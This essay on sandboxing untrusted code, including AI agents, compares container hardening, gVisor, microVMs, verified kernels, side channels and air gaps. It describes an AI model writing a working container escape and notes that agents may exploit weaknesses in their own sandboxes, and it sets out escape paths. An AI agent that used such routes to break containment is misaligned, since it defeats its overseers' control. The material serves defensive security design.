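Tighter seccomp lists can improve on the defaults. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a 2026 survey, describes Confine, a tool that works out which system calls a container's programs need. In tests on 150 Docker images, it blocked 145 or more calls, which closed off 51 known kernel flaws. Another method looks for suspicious sequences of calls and could have stopped 60–86% of the exploits that Confine's lists missed. A third, SHARD, limits which kernel code each application can run. It stopped 90% of attacks, with a slowdown of 0–36%.

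These results support the claim that hardening stops most attacks, if an attack means exploiting one flaw chosen without regard to the defences. But a determined attacker can try several. In that test, an attacker who picked one of the 35 flaws at random would have a 23% chance of success against Docker. An attacker who picked five would have about a 75% chance that at least one worked. The protection from hardening therefore depends on how many working exploits an attacker can obtain.

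Rory McCune's reassessment of container security is about that cost. In *Container security fundamentals part 6*, part of a series on the layers that protect containers, McCune (2023) called seccomp the "last line of defense". His 2026 experiment with an AI model, described in *Do containers still contain?*, changed his mind about how far anyone could rely on those layers. He had come across the kernel flaw but didn't have the programming skill to turn it into an escape. In earlier years he would have waited to see whether somebody else did. Instead, he gave the model a way to test its attempts and left it to work, and it produced the escape in two hours for $13.

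McCune also warns against relying on containers whose contents come from an untrusted source. He asks people to check each use of containers against their threat model rather than stop using them. His argument is about standard Docker-style isolation, and he doesn't report trying the escape against a hardened container, where some of the settings in the table might have stopped it. But if each further attempt costs about as much as the first, a barrier that defeats most exploits delays an attacker much less than it used to.

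### What hardening can't close

Hardening a container reduces its access to the shared kernel but doesn't remove it. Wiederhake (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Container*, lists several kernel flaws from 2026 that attackers could use to escape. One of them, GhostLock, had been in the kernel's locking code since 2011, and a public exploit for it gave an ordinary user root access in five seconds. Programs with several threads need locks to coordinate their work, so an operator can't simply ban them. Exploiting another flaw, in networking code, required creating a network namespace, which Wiederhake says containers can do by default. A stricter filter could remove that ability, so hardening helps more against this flaw than against GhostLock.

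Hardening also disables some features that useful programs need, as Docker learned from its first fix for Copy Fail. The GNOME engineer gives another example from OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, where operators often restore two capabilities so that a container can build other containers. Without a user namespace, root inside such a container is also root on the host, though it lacks most of root's powers.

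Some products give up much more protection. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five systems for running code written by AI. Four use microVMs or a user-space kernel. The fifth, Daytona, uses ordinary containers and starts them in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's seccomp list and rules out user namespaces. It also runs Docker inside Docker, which usually needs privileged mode.

The case for a hardened container is therefore strongest when the operator knows exactly what will run in it. A company can test its own web service, list the system calls it makes and block the rest. A coding agent may install a compiler and later start a database, so its operator has to allow more calls or keep interrupting its work. Docker now sells microVMs for such agents. Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* explains that each microVM has a private copy of Docker, so an agent can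 build and run containers without access to the host's copy.

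## The case that a separate kernel is the minimum

Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' short programs, accepts any Linux program that a customer uploads, so Amazon can't write a narrow list of permitted system calls for each one. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, along with 52 kinds of ioctl, a catch-all call for sending commands to devices. Amazon would break customers' programs if it blocked those calls, but allowing them would expose the host's kernel to anybody with an account.

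A second kernel avoids this choice. The untrusted code can use every feature of the guest kernel, because the host doesn't rely on that kernel for protection. The host has to defend only the layer underneath, which can be much smaller.

GhostLock, the locking flaw that a container's operator can't filter out, shows the advantage of a separate kernel. In a virtual machine, the same attack would exploit the guest kernel, so the attacker would become root in the guest but would still need a way to reach the host.

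NVIDIA therefore advises developers to use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel, whether through a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. Prasakis also argues for a separate kernel, but adds that security depends on the quality of the implementation too.

### One file request in three designs

Suppose a program in a plain container opens `notes.txt`, a file that it is allowed to read. The host's kernel handles the whole request. It checks the system call against the seccomp list, looks up the name in the container's file tree, checks the permissions and returns a number that the program uses to refer to the open file. The program also uses the host's file systems and page cache directly, as Agache and colleagues point out. A single flaw in this code may be enough for an escape.

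gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the user-space kernel. CloudKernels, a blog by developers of container software, explains that this program implements as many calls as it can and forwards the rest, such as those for reading and writing files, to the host. For `notes.txt`, the user-space kernel interprets the name, decides whether the program may have the file, and makes its own request to the host for the contents.

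An attacker usually needs two flaws to escape gVisor. Exploiting the first, in gVisor's user-space kernel, gives the attacker control of an ordinary host process that is allowed only a short list of system calls. The second must be in the host kernel code that handles those calls.

In a microVM, the guest kernel receives the program's system call, finds `notes.txt` in its own file system and checks the permissions. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the request goes no further. Otherwise the guest kernel requests certain numbered blocks from its disk. The disk is simulated, so an ordinary process on the host handles the request. In Amazon's design that process is Firecracker, which reads the matching part of a disk image and copies it into the guest's memory. The host's kernel still does the reading, but the request it receives gives a position in a large file that Firecracker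 opened. The request doesn't include the name `notes.txt` or any of the options that the program chose.

To escape the virtual machine, the attacker first needs control of the guest kernel. This may take no effort, because operators often make an agent root inside its own virtual machine. The attacker can then send malformed requests to the simulated disk or network card to try to take over Firecracker.

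Amazon's engineers planned for that possibility. Before the guest starts, a wrapper called the jailer puts the Firecracker process in a nearly empty file tree, removes its privileges and limits it to 24 system calls and 30 kinds of ioctl. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is then effectively inside a hardened container, and needs a flaw in the host's kernel to go further. Hardening is most effective here because Amazon's engineers wrote the one program the jailer has to confine.

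Kata Containers brings the same idea to ordinary container tools. If a requested file is on a simulated disk, the guest kernel handles the name. If the file is in a folder shared from the host, the guest has to pass the name to software on the host, which opens the real file.

### What the processor does

A processor normally has a privileged mode for the kernel and an unprivileged mode for everything else. Neither works well for a guest kernel, because it couldn't manage its own programs' memory in unprivileged mode and would control the host in the ordinary privileged mode.

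Hardware virtualisation, such as Intel's VT-x, adds a second pair of modes for guests. The guest kernel runs in the privileged one and manages its programs at close to full speed. When it attempts certain operations, such as using a simulated device, the processor stops the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which engineers call an exit.

The processor also translates memory addresses twice. The guest kernel's tables determine which part of the guest's memory each program can use, and the hypervisor's tables map the guest's memory to the host's physical memory. If the hypervisor gives a guest 256 MB, the guest kernel can write any address into its own tables, but the second translation will lead either to those 256 MB or to an exit. A hostile guest kernel therefore can't read another guest's memory just by putting its address in those tables.

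Containers have no equivalent of the second translation. The shared kernel maintains every container's memory tables, so a program that takes over that kernel can rewrite them all. In a virtual machine, a program that takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the first set of tables but not the second.

The hypervisor still has to set up the second set correctly and handle every exit. On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, built into the host's kernel, controls the processor's guest modes, and the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary process such as Firecracker, simulates the devices. Virtual machines on a Linux host therefore share a kernel beneath them, but unlike containers, they can't make system calls to it. A flaw in KVM could still let an attacker bypass the jailer.

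gVisor can use these processor modes too, which blurs the line between a user-space kernel and a virtual machine. In LWN's *Comments on "Updates in container isolation"* (2018), readers of the Linux news site explained that with KVM, gVisor's kernel runs in the guest's privileged mode, where a virtual machine would normally have Linux. From the host's point of view it remains an unprivileged process.

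A reader in the same discussion pointed out that a virtual machine's guest kernel is inside the sandbox, so it can't add anything for an attacker to use against the host. The article had argued that Kata expands the attack surface by adding this second kernel, and its author conceded the reader's point. A flaw in the guest kernel can still harm whatever the user has put in the virtual machine, including an agent's project files.

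### What the guest can still attack

An attacker who controls a guest kernel can attack every device that the host simulates. QEMU, the monitor that Kata and most similar projects used in 2020, supports more than 40 devices, including video and sound, and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and supports network cards, disks, serial ports and a minimal keyboard controller. The keyboard code takes fewer than 50 lines and the disk code about 1,400.

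Firecracker is also written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. KVM adds another 120,000 lines of code, but QEMU depends on KVM too, so nearly all of the difference in code size comes from the monitor.

This distinction matters because "use a VM" can mean either a general-purpose virtual machine or a stripped-down one. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for an agent skilled at hacking. The firm mentions the display as an innocuous feature that gives an attacker more to exploit. Firecracker has no display, which removes one target but doesn't prove that the remaining ones are safe.

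The monitor's complexity also affects what an attacker can do after taking it over. QEMU can need up to 270 system calls, more than any other package in the version of Ubuntu that Agache and colleagues cite. If an operator allowed all of them, an attacker who took over QEMU would have almost as much access to the host's kernel as a program in a default Docker container. In 2018, one of the LWN readers made a similar argument for gVisor over Kata, saying that QEMU probably needed a looser sandbox. Firecracker's short list of allowed system calls largely removes that concern for microVMs that use it with the jailer.

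Shared folders are riskier than simulated disks because the host has to interpret file names that someone else may have chosen. In a flaw from 2017, links in container files could direct the host to the wrong folder. An LWN reader showed that the flaw affected both Kata and gVisor, which then used the same protocol for sharing folders. A second kernel couldn't help because the host was granting access to the wrong folder.

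Firecracker's developers chose to support disks and not shared folders because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only read and write numbered blocks touches much less of the host's kernel. This is inconvenient for somebody who wants to edit a project on the host while an agent works on it in the guest, since the two can't simply use the same folder.

Networking creates another path into the host. Firecracker connects its simulated network card to a virtual interface in the host's kernel, so the host has to process packets that the guest composed. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox without this card. The guest can communicate with the host only through a direct channel with three numbered ports. One port carries requests for internet access to a program on the host, which decides whether to make the connection.

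Removing the card still leaves a need for careful host software. Ghosh's system has about 25,600 lines of code, some of which has to interpret messages from a hostile guest. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found nine faults, and Ghosh fixed them all. The first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer, so it lacks one of the layers in Amazon's design.

Graphics processors are a harder case, because AI programs often need them. Firecracker's developers removed support for them. gVisor lets a container use some NVIDIA hardware, but Adam the Automator, a site for system administrators, warns that this feature still exposes parts of the host's kernel. An operator who needs a graphics processor may therefore have to accept a weaker sandbox than its design documents describe.

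Even a guest with no devices would share the processor's caches with its neighbours, and researchers have found ways to read secrets through those caches. Advocates of a second kernel generally accept these remaining risks, but argue that it gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw and that the attacker often needs more than one.

### Start time, memory and speed

Amazon initially ran each Lambda function in a container and gave each customer separate virtual machines. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that traditional virtual machines couldn't scale as fast as customers wanted. They typically took seconds to start, and Amazon built Firecracker to cut that to a fraction of a second.

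Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts a guest and reaches the application in under 125 milliseconds. In a heavier test, they started 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time, and 99% started within 146 milliseconds when Firecracker was configured beforehand.

These times depend on a small guest kernel. The standard kernel from Ubuntu 18.04 took a further 900 milliseconds, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't simulate.

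Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so Amazon keeps some microVMs running in advance. The average number it needs is

*pool size = new microVMs per second × seconds to create each one*

At a start time of 125 milliseconds, a service that needed 1,000 new microVMs per second would have to keep 125 ready. If each took two seconds to start, it would have to keep 2,000 ready.

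Memory was the other obstacle. Lambda functions can be as small as 128 MB, and Amazon initially aimed to add no more than about 10% to that. The researchers measured how much memory each monitor used beyond the guest's assigned memory, and how fast one connection could deliver data into the guest.

| Monitor | Extra memory per virtual machine | As a share of a 128 MB function | Network speed into the guest |
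|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | about 3 MB | 2% | 15.6 Gb/s |
| Intel Cloud Hypervisor | about 13 MB | 10% | 23.1 Gb/s |
| QEMU | about 131 MB | 102% | 23.8 Gb/s |

A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of that size. QEMU's overhead for 8,000 guests would use all of that memory before any customer's program ran. Firecracker's overhead would be about 24 GB. These figures exclude the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the guest's own share.

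Firecracker did worse on speed. The host could move 44 Gb/s over the same kind of network connection, nearly three times as much as the guest. The gap was larger for small disk reads. The hardware could do over 340,000 per second, but a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 because Firecracker handled them one at a time. Amazon found these speeds adequate for Lambda, whose functions are mostly short, but they could be a nuisance for a coding agent that reads thousands of source files.

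Those measurements used version 0.20 of Firecracker, and the developers expected to fix the disk bottleneck. Ghosh's 2026 system uses version 1.17, so the disk and network figures may well overstate the current slowdown. Low memory use and fast startup depend more on the basic design, so those figures are probably a better guide to current versions.

gVisor spreads its costs differently. It doesn't have to start a full guest kernel, but it adds work to system calls. A program that computes for a long time in its own memory will barely notice, while one that constantly opens files or sends small messages may slow down a lot. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* accordingly gives slower performance on programs that make many system calls as gVisor's main cost.

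The size of the slowdown depends partly on how gVisor intercepts the calls. With KVM, a call forces a slow exit from the guest only when gVisor's kernel itself needs something from the host, as one LWN reader explained to another who thought every call did. For instance, reading the program's own process number needn't involve the host, but reading a new file usually does.

Virtual machines can also be difficult to set up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose gVisor for *ClawLess*, a design for confining AI agents, partly because setting up virtual machines requires high privileges on the host, which they call infeasible in cloud environments. That is too strong as a general claim, since Amazon runs Firecracker on its own cloud by using whole physical servers, and Microsoft's cloud offers Kata. But it can be true for a customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine from a provider that doesn't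 allow another one inside it.

Lu and colleagues rate the security of gVisor and Kata as "High" and that of standard Docker as "Low". They count 37 published vulnerabilities for Docker over ten years, five of them severe, and one for gVisor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Docker, because gVisor has existed only since 2018 and has fewer users. But the Docker count presumably leaves out flaws in Linux itself, such as GhostLock, which are the main reason for wanting a second kernel.

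### The objection that a second kernel uses more of the first

The measurements by Anjali and colleagues that counted against Bottomley's metric can also be used to argue against this view. gVisor caused the host's kernel to run slightly more code than a plain container did, and even Firecracker caused it to run more than a process with no added isolation did. If any line of the host's kernel may contain a flaw, running more of them seems to increase the risk.

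This is partly because these systems rely heavily on Linux. Firecracker's developers left disk access, scheduling and memory management to the host, because good versions of these can take decades to write and Amazon's staff already knew how to operate the Linux ones. They acknowledge that this means trusting more code. They also cite an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, which found that running a program under virtualisation used fewer of the host kernel's functions than running it directly. The totals evidently depend on the workload and on how researchers count.

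The main reply is that an attacker needs to control what the kernel code does, not just get it to run. A program in a container can choose among hundreds of system calls and fill in their arguments as it likes. It can try an obsolete feature with a nonsensical option, which is how many kernel flaws are found. A guest asking for a disk block can choose little more than the block's position, the amount of data and where to put it. Firecracker checks the request, then makes its own ordinary call to the host. That call may run thousands of lines of kernel code, but mostly on values that Firecracker supplied.

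In a microVM, a program attempting the Copy Fail attack would get the unusual socket it needs from the guest kernel, and could corrupt only the guest's cached files. Firecracker has no reason to open such a socket on the host. In gVisor, the attack would get through only if the user-space kernel opened one on the program's behalf. A count of lines of code would not reflect these differences, since the vulnerable code would add very little to the total.

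Agache and colleagues' second reply draws on Li and colleagues' finding that commonly used kernel code has few serious flaws. In Amazon's experience, a monitor uses mostly this common code, so the kernel code it runs should be safer than average. This is the builders' own impression of their product, and GhostLock is a counterexample, because locks are among the most common kernel features. A monitor uses locks too, but an attacker would have to make it use them in the particular way that triggers the flaw.

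The objection does show that a second kernel should be judged by the software between it and the first kernel, rather than by how little of the first kernel it uses. If the monitor passes on whatever the guest sends, the guest regains much of the control it had in a container. If an attacker takes over the monitor, the number of system calls the monitor is allowed to make becomes the best measure of what is left to attack, which is why the jailer matters.

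### Where a second kernel is already standard

Amazon began moving Lambda to Firecracker in 2018 and also uses it for Fargate, its service for running containers without managing servers. By 2020, Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month. Customers get a separate kernel by default. For Microsoft's cloud, Adam the Automator lists Kata as the way to get one on the Kubernetes service and Hyper-V isolation as the way on Container Apps.

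Kubernetes leaves the choice to the operator, who can select gVisor or Kata with one setting if the cluster has them installed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a newer Kubernetes project, Agent Sandbox, which creates isolated environments for code written by AI and can keep some running in advance, as Lambda does. Its example puts gVisor around a hardened container with no root account, no capabilities and a read-only filesystem. The two views are compatible in practice, since an operator can both remove the program's privileges and give it a second kernel.

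E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which run agents' code remotely, use microVMs. Prasakis compares 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, and lists 12 as giving each workload a separate kernel. Seven share a kernel by default, two rely on a programming language's runtime, and Daytona is listed under both shared and separate kernels. MicroVMs are probably overrepresented in this sample, because Prasakis was looking for products similar to SideKernel, which uses one.

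Prasakis places the built-in sandboxes of the major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build) among the tools that rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. These tools start quickly and work directly on the user's files. Prasakis leaves for a separate study how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, a macOS feature that applies a policy to each process.

In its deployment guide, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, advises choosing controls according to the threat model and combining several where security matters most. It doesn't prescribe one kind of isolation.

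On a Mac, containers also get some of the protection of a virtual machine, because Docker needs Linux and runs them inside a Linux virtual machine. A program that escapes its container must still get out of that virtual machine to reach the user's files on macOS, unless the user has shared those files. But it may be able to reach the other containers, since they all use the same Linux kernel. Protecting the containers from one another as well as protecting the host takes a separate kernel for each container.

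The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, uses different barriers for different experiments. Its tools can run evaluations in containers, and it offers virtual machines for high-risk ones. AISI has said that its primary concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident. A container may well be enough to prevent that. But AISI also runs a growing number of tests in which the agent is supposed to try to escape.

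Official British advice likewise treats isolation as a matter of degree. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It intends to replace this with formal guidance later. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and strengthen the controls as its autonomy increases.

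The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes, and encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation. Turner describes a four-level scale in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It ranges from running an agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware, which is stricter than a virtual machine on a shared server. For particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC says the most robust approach is an isolated and disconnected environment, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand.

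## The case that only physical separation is a true barrier

The NCSC's strictest option, disconnecting a machine, removes a path altogether, which makes it a hard barrier against attacks along that path. gVisor and microVMs instead put more software between the program and the host, and that software has to work correctly every time an attacker tests it.

Wheeler argues for removal partly because attackers have always found vulnerabilities in software that keeps programs apart. The hardware underneath can fail too. Rowhammer, for example, is a defect in memory chips that lets a program change data it has no permission to touch. In 2015 Google's Project Zero team showed that a program could use it to gain kernel privileges. Such an attack might defeat even a hypervisor with no bugs, whereas programs on separate computers share no memory chips.

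Wheeler also thinks separate machines are the easier way to deal with covert channels. Developers would otherwise have to find every component that two programs share, including caches and the registers used for arithmetic, and stop each program from detecting the other's use of it. Giving each program its own processor removes all those channels at once. Separate machines therefore became the standard for judging isolation software, which can at best imitate them.

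### Rushby's separation kernel

In 1981 the computer scientist John Rushby turned this yardstick into a definition. Builders of military systems were then trying to put all of a system's security rules into one kernel and prove that it enforced them. But ordinary services kept needing exemptions. A program that managed a printer's queue, for example, had to read secret files and delete less secret ones after printing them, a combination the rules forbade. Designers let such programs break the rules and called them trusted processes, so a proof about the kernel was no longer enough to show that the whole system was secure.

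Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, suggested starting from an imaginary system in which each user has a private computer with a dedicated line to a shared file server. Only the file server needs to be trustworthy, because the users' computers have no other connection to each other. The designer can then work out what the file server must and must not do without worrying about the other machines.

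Giving each component its own computer is often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel, which runs all the components on one processor. The kernel makes the shared computer indistinguishable, to the components, from a set of separate machines joined by known wires, and it enforces no other security policy.

His example was a kernel built at a British defence research establishment, which took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its designers kept it that small by leaving out features. Each program had a fixed block of memory and its own devices, which no other program could use, and kept the processor until it released it. They also banned direct memory access (DMA), because it lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, and so bypasses the processor's memory protection.

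Rushby then set out what somebody would have to prove. Suppose two programs, Red and Black, share a computer whose complete state is *s*. Let *R(s)* be the part of the state that makes up Red's own machine, and *B(s)* the part that makes up Black's. Whenever the kernel carries out an operation *op* for Red, two equations must hold:

*R(op(s)) = op′(R(s))*

*B(op(s)) = B(s)*

Here *op′* is what the operation would do on Red's own private computer. The first equation means that Red gets the same result as it would on that computer, and the second means that nothing changes for Black. Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of what to run next. One requires that the output of Red's devices depend only on Red's part of the state.

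Most useful systems need some communication between programs, and it is harder to prove that two programs have only the permitted channels than that they have none. Rushby's solution was to remove the permitted channels and prove that the programs are then isolated. For example, if Red and Black communicate through shared memory, the prover replaces it with two unconnected copies, one for each program. If Red and Black are then completely isolated, the shared memory must have been their only channel.

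The six conditions describe what the computer's memory contains, but not how long anything takes. In Rushby's example, a program with access to a clock could measure how long it waited for its turn, and so learn something about what the other program was doing. It couldn't do this from a separate machine. A kernel might therefore satisfy all six conditions and still isolate programs less well than separate machines would, because of the kind of timing leak that worried Lampson.

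### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known kernel with proofs of this kind is seL4. It is a microkernel, so file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). Linux is thousands of times larger, partly because it includes those components.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several layers of proof. The central one shows that the kernel's source code behaves exactly as specified. Another shows that the specification enforces isolation, so a program can't change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation. A third connects the source code to the machine code the processor runs, which removes the need to trust the compiler. These results hold only if the system is set up correctly, and for some configurations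 a proof covers that step too.

Researchers finished the central proof in 2009, after 11 person-years of work. The proof is 200,000 lines long, mostly written by hand, and covers 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. That is a strong reason to keep a kernel small if you want to prove anything about it.

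The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since then. It has found defects in parts the proofs don't cover, including hardware assumptions and start-up code. This contrast is fairly good evidence that the proofs work, since the same people wrote both kinds of code.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. On Arm processors, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as documented and that devices with direct memory access behave correctly. Rushby's example avoided that last problem by banning such devices. Heiser writes that the proofs' guarantees can't be relied on if an attack like Rowhammer makes the hardware malfunction.

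These proofs also leave out timing. The confidentiality proof covers information that programs could pass through the kernel's memory, but not information they could pass through how long operations take. In *Verification and cross-domain communication update*, a talk for the September 2026 seL4 Summit, Sison described work on proving that seL4 can block timing leaks as still under way.

According to Heiser, seL4's proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, which is a more immediate problem for anyone hoping to use it to keep hostile virtual machines apart on a large server. The seL4 Foundation also lists Intel's virtualisation features among the unverified configurations in which people have found defects. In 2026 it released a version that fixed problems the proofs don't cover, some of them relevant to security. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks the AI company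 Anthropic for reporting a number of these problems.

Cloud customers can now rent a server with a partly verified hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component, so a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should not expose customers' data. Amazon has proved that the component keeps that data private and unaltered, but so far only for the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proofs also assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct.

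Wheeler's exception for formally proved software had little practical use when he wrote, because such software was very rare. These systems make it more useful, but their proofs don't cover the processor, where many leaks between virtual machines begin.

### Leaks through a shared processor

To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in a cache, a small and fast memory. An attacker can time memory accesses to work out what is in the cache, and from that infer data they have no permission to read. Researchers disclosed the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in 2018.

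VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, applies the idea to virtual machines. The processor bases its guesses on records of what programs did earlier. AMD's Zen processors did not properly distinguish records of guest code from records of host code. A guest could therefore leave records that led the processor to make wrong guesses useful to the attacker when the host ran QEMU, the guest's monitor. Some Intel processors were vulnerable too.

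SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack extracts data at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 processor. The researchers found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Copying a gigabyte at that speed would take about a year, so the attack threatened keys more than large files.

VMScape let an attacker in a guest read the memory of that guest's own copy of QEMU, which might contain secrets the host was keeping from the guest, but not a neighbouring guest's memory. News coverage tended to overstate this, describing the attack as breaking the isolation between cloud customers. One of the paper's authors, posting online as jcjgraf, wrote that it "is not a cross-VM attack". Linux already cleared the processor's records when it switched from one guest to another, but not when it switched from a guest to that guest's copy of QEMU, because the two run as a single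 process.

The fix is to clear the records at that switch too. The kernel notes when a processor has run a guest that might be malicious and clears the records before the monitor next runs, according to Linux documentation quoted in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, a post to a security mailing list (Solar Designer, 2025). Xen, another hypervisor, didn't have the problem because it runs the equivalent of QEMU inside something it treats as a separate guest, and it already clears the records between guests.

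Another attack, described by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues in *Rain*, did reach a neighbouring customer's data by combining two flaws from 2018 that cloud companies had treated as under control. The first let a guest read whatever was in the fastest cache of the processor core it was using, so cloud companies kept other customers' data out of that cache. The second undid that protection by letting a guest make the hypervisor load data of the attacker's choice into the cache.

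The team rented virtual machines on Google's cloud and tried to use one to steal the private key of a web server running in another. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent finding the right place in memory. Reading the key took less than half an hour, although the leak ran at only about one byte per second and roughly half the bytes were wrong on any one attempt. In a further test with heavy activity on the same machine, all ten runs succeeded. Google and Amazon told the team that their monitoring systems had not detected anything.

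On Amazon's cloud, the same attack obtained only unimportant data about the host. Amazon had removed customers' memory from its hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor could not load that memory into the cache by mistake. This is a software measure, but like physical separation, it puts the secret out of reach instead of blocking each known way of reading it. Google has since adopted a related measure, and both companies have patched the flaw the attack used.

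*Rain* shows that an ordinary customer could carry out such an attack on a commercial cloud. The attack depended on older Intel processors, which cloud companies keep for years. Newer ones have a hardware fix. An attacker must also share a physical machine with the victim. The team arranged this by renting whole machines and running both the attacker's and the victim's virtual machines on them, to avoid endangering anyone else's data.

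Workloads on the same host can share its page cache as well as its processors. This cache, which Copy Fail corrupted, can also reveal what a neighbour has been doing, because a file loads faster if the neighbour has just read it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) tested containers, gVisor, Kata and full virtual machines, and found that they could leak in this way when their storage ultimately came from the same files on the host. The study measured the leak but didn't build a complete attack. Its results suggest that the choice of storage can matter as much as the choice of sandbox.

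### What a dedicated machine fixes

The first step towards physical separation is to stop sharing the computer. The British government's *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014) gave the reason when it warned public cloud customers to accept that their adversaries could legitimately buy a service "next door". It described two ways to keep customers' computing apart, a hypervisor or separate physical hardware, and said good virtualisation was enough for most of the government's everyday official data.

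Cloud companies already avoid some kinds of sharing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that two customers never use the same processor core at the same time, so they don't share the fastest caches. Most types of virtual machine keep the same cores for as long as they run. Smaller virtual machines may still share the last and largest cache with another customer. To avoid this, customers can rent a virtual machine big enough to fill every core that uses that cache, or pay for a dedicated host, which is a physical server with no other customers on it.

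A dedicated host would stop the attack in *Rain*, because the attacker could not get onto the machine. Amazon and Google confirmed to the researchers that their dedicated and shared servers use the same hardware and software and differ only in which virtual machines the company places on them, so the protection comes entirely from keeping other customers' virtual machines off the host.

Having no other customers on the server doesn't help if the hostile program belongs to the customer. Somebody who rents a dedicated host and runs an untrusted AI agent in one virtual machine and a password store in another has recreated the problem of a shared server. This can also happen by accident. *Host and Instance Features*, an older AWS white paper, explains that "dedicated instances" may share hardware with other virtual machines from the same account. A dedicated host lets the customer control which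 physical server each virtual machine runs on.

Dedicated hosts wouldn't have stopped VMScape either, because the guest attacks the virtual machine monitor beneath it, which runs even when no other customer shares the host. To remove that path, the customer needs a bare-metal server, which has no hypervisor, and has to give the whole server to the untrusted program.

Even then, a hostile program with full control of the hardware might alter the machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, and so attack the next customer to use it. Amazon uses a separate security chip to check the firmware each time the server starts. Wheeler adds that operators should manage a fleet of such servers over a separate network and assume that every server is malicious, because the management system can reach them all.

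Separate computers therefore remove the paths through shared processors and memory, but not those through the network. Switching a computer off may not close the network paths. Wheeler points out that machines with Intel's Active Management Technology can obey network commands while they are off, because a small second computer inside stays on. To be certain, somebody has to unplug the cable and check that there is no wireless connection.

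### Air gaps and one-way links

The US government's glossary for national security systems, which NIST reproduces, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected and have no automated logical connection. Data may cross it "only manually, under human control", so a computer still counts as air-gapped if someone brings it files on a USB stick every morning.

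An air gap can also surround a group of machines, such as fifty company computers connected only to each other. As Wheeler notes, network attacks still work within such a group, so one infected USB stick could endanger all fifty.

Some organisations need a regular flow of data in only one direction, so they use a data diode. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. No software fault can make data flow backwards, because the hardware cannot send it. A power station might use one to send out turbine readings while preventing anybody from sending commands in. An intelligence agency might install one the other way round, to bring documents in without letting secrets out.

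Diodes are awkward to use because most network software relies on replies. When one computer sends another a file, the receiver normally acknowledges each part, and the sender repeats anything that went missing. With a diode, a computer on the sending side has to supply the acknowledgements, and one on the receiving side passes on whatever arrives. The sender gets no confirmation that the transfer worked, so it may send everything more than once.

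A diode also doesn't check what passes in the permitted direction. The agency's inward link could carry malware with the documents, although the malware couldn't use the link to send anything back. Many organisations therefore add software that inspects or converts the files. This reintroduces a guarded path, although the software guarding it has less to do.

If data has to flow both ways, the designer must decide how to check what leaves the protected side. Rushby described the ACCAT Guard, which joined a highly classified network to a less classified one. Messages could move freely into the more secret network, but a security officer had to read every message going the other way and decide whether to release it. A person can recognise a secret document, but is unlikely to notice information hidden in its spacing or choice of words. Lampson had made the same point about bills, where the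 amount charged can hide information.

Rushby's other example was a network encryption device that had to let a small amount of unencrypted data bypass the encryption so that messages could reach the right place. He put a simple program on the bypass to check that everything passing through had the form of ordinary addressing information. He believed this could reduce the rate of secret communication to an acceptable level, but did not suggest it would reach zero.

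### What people carry across

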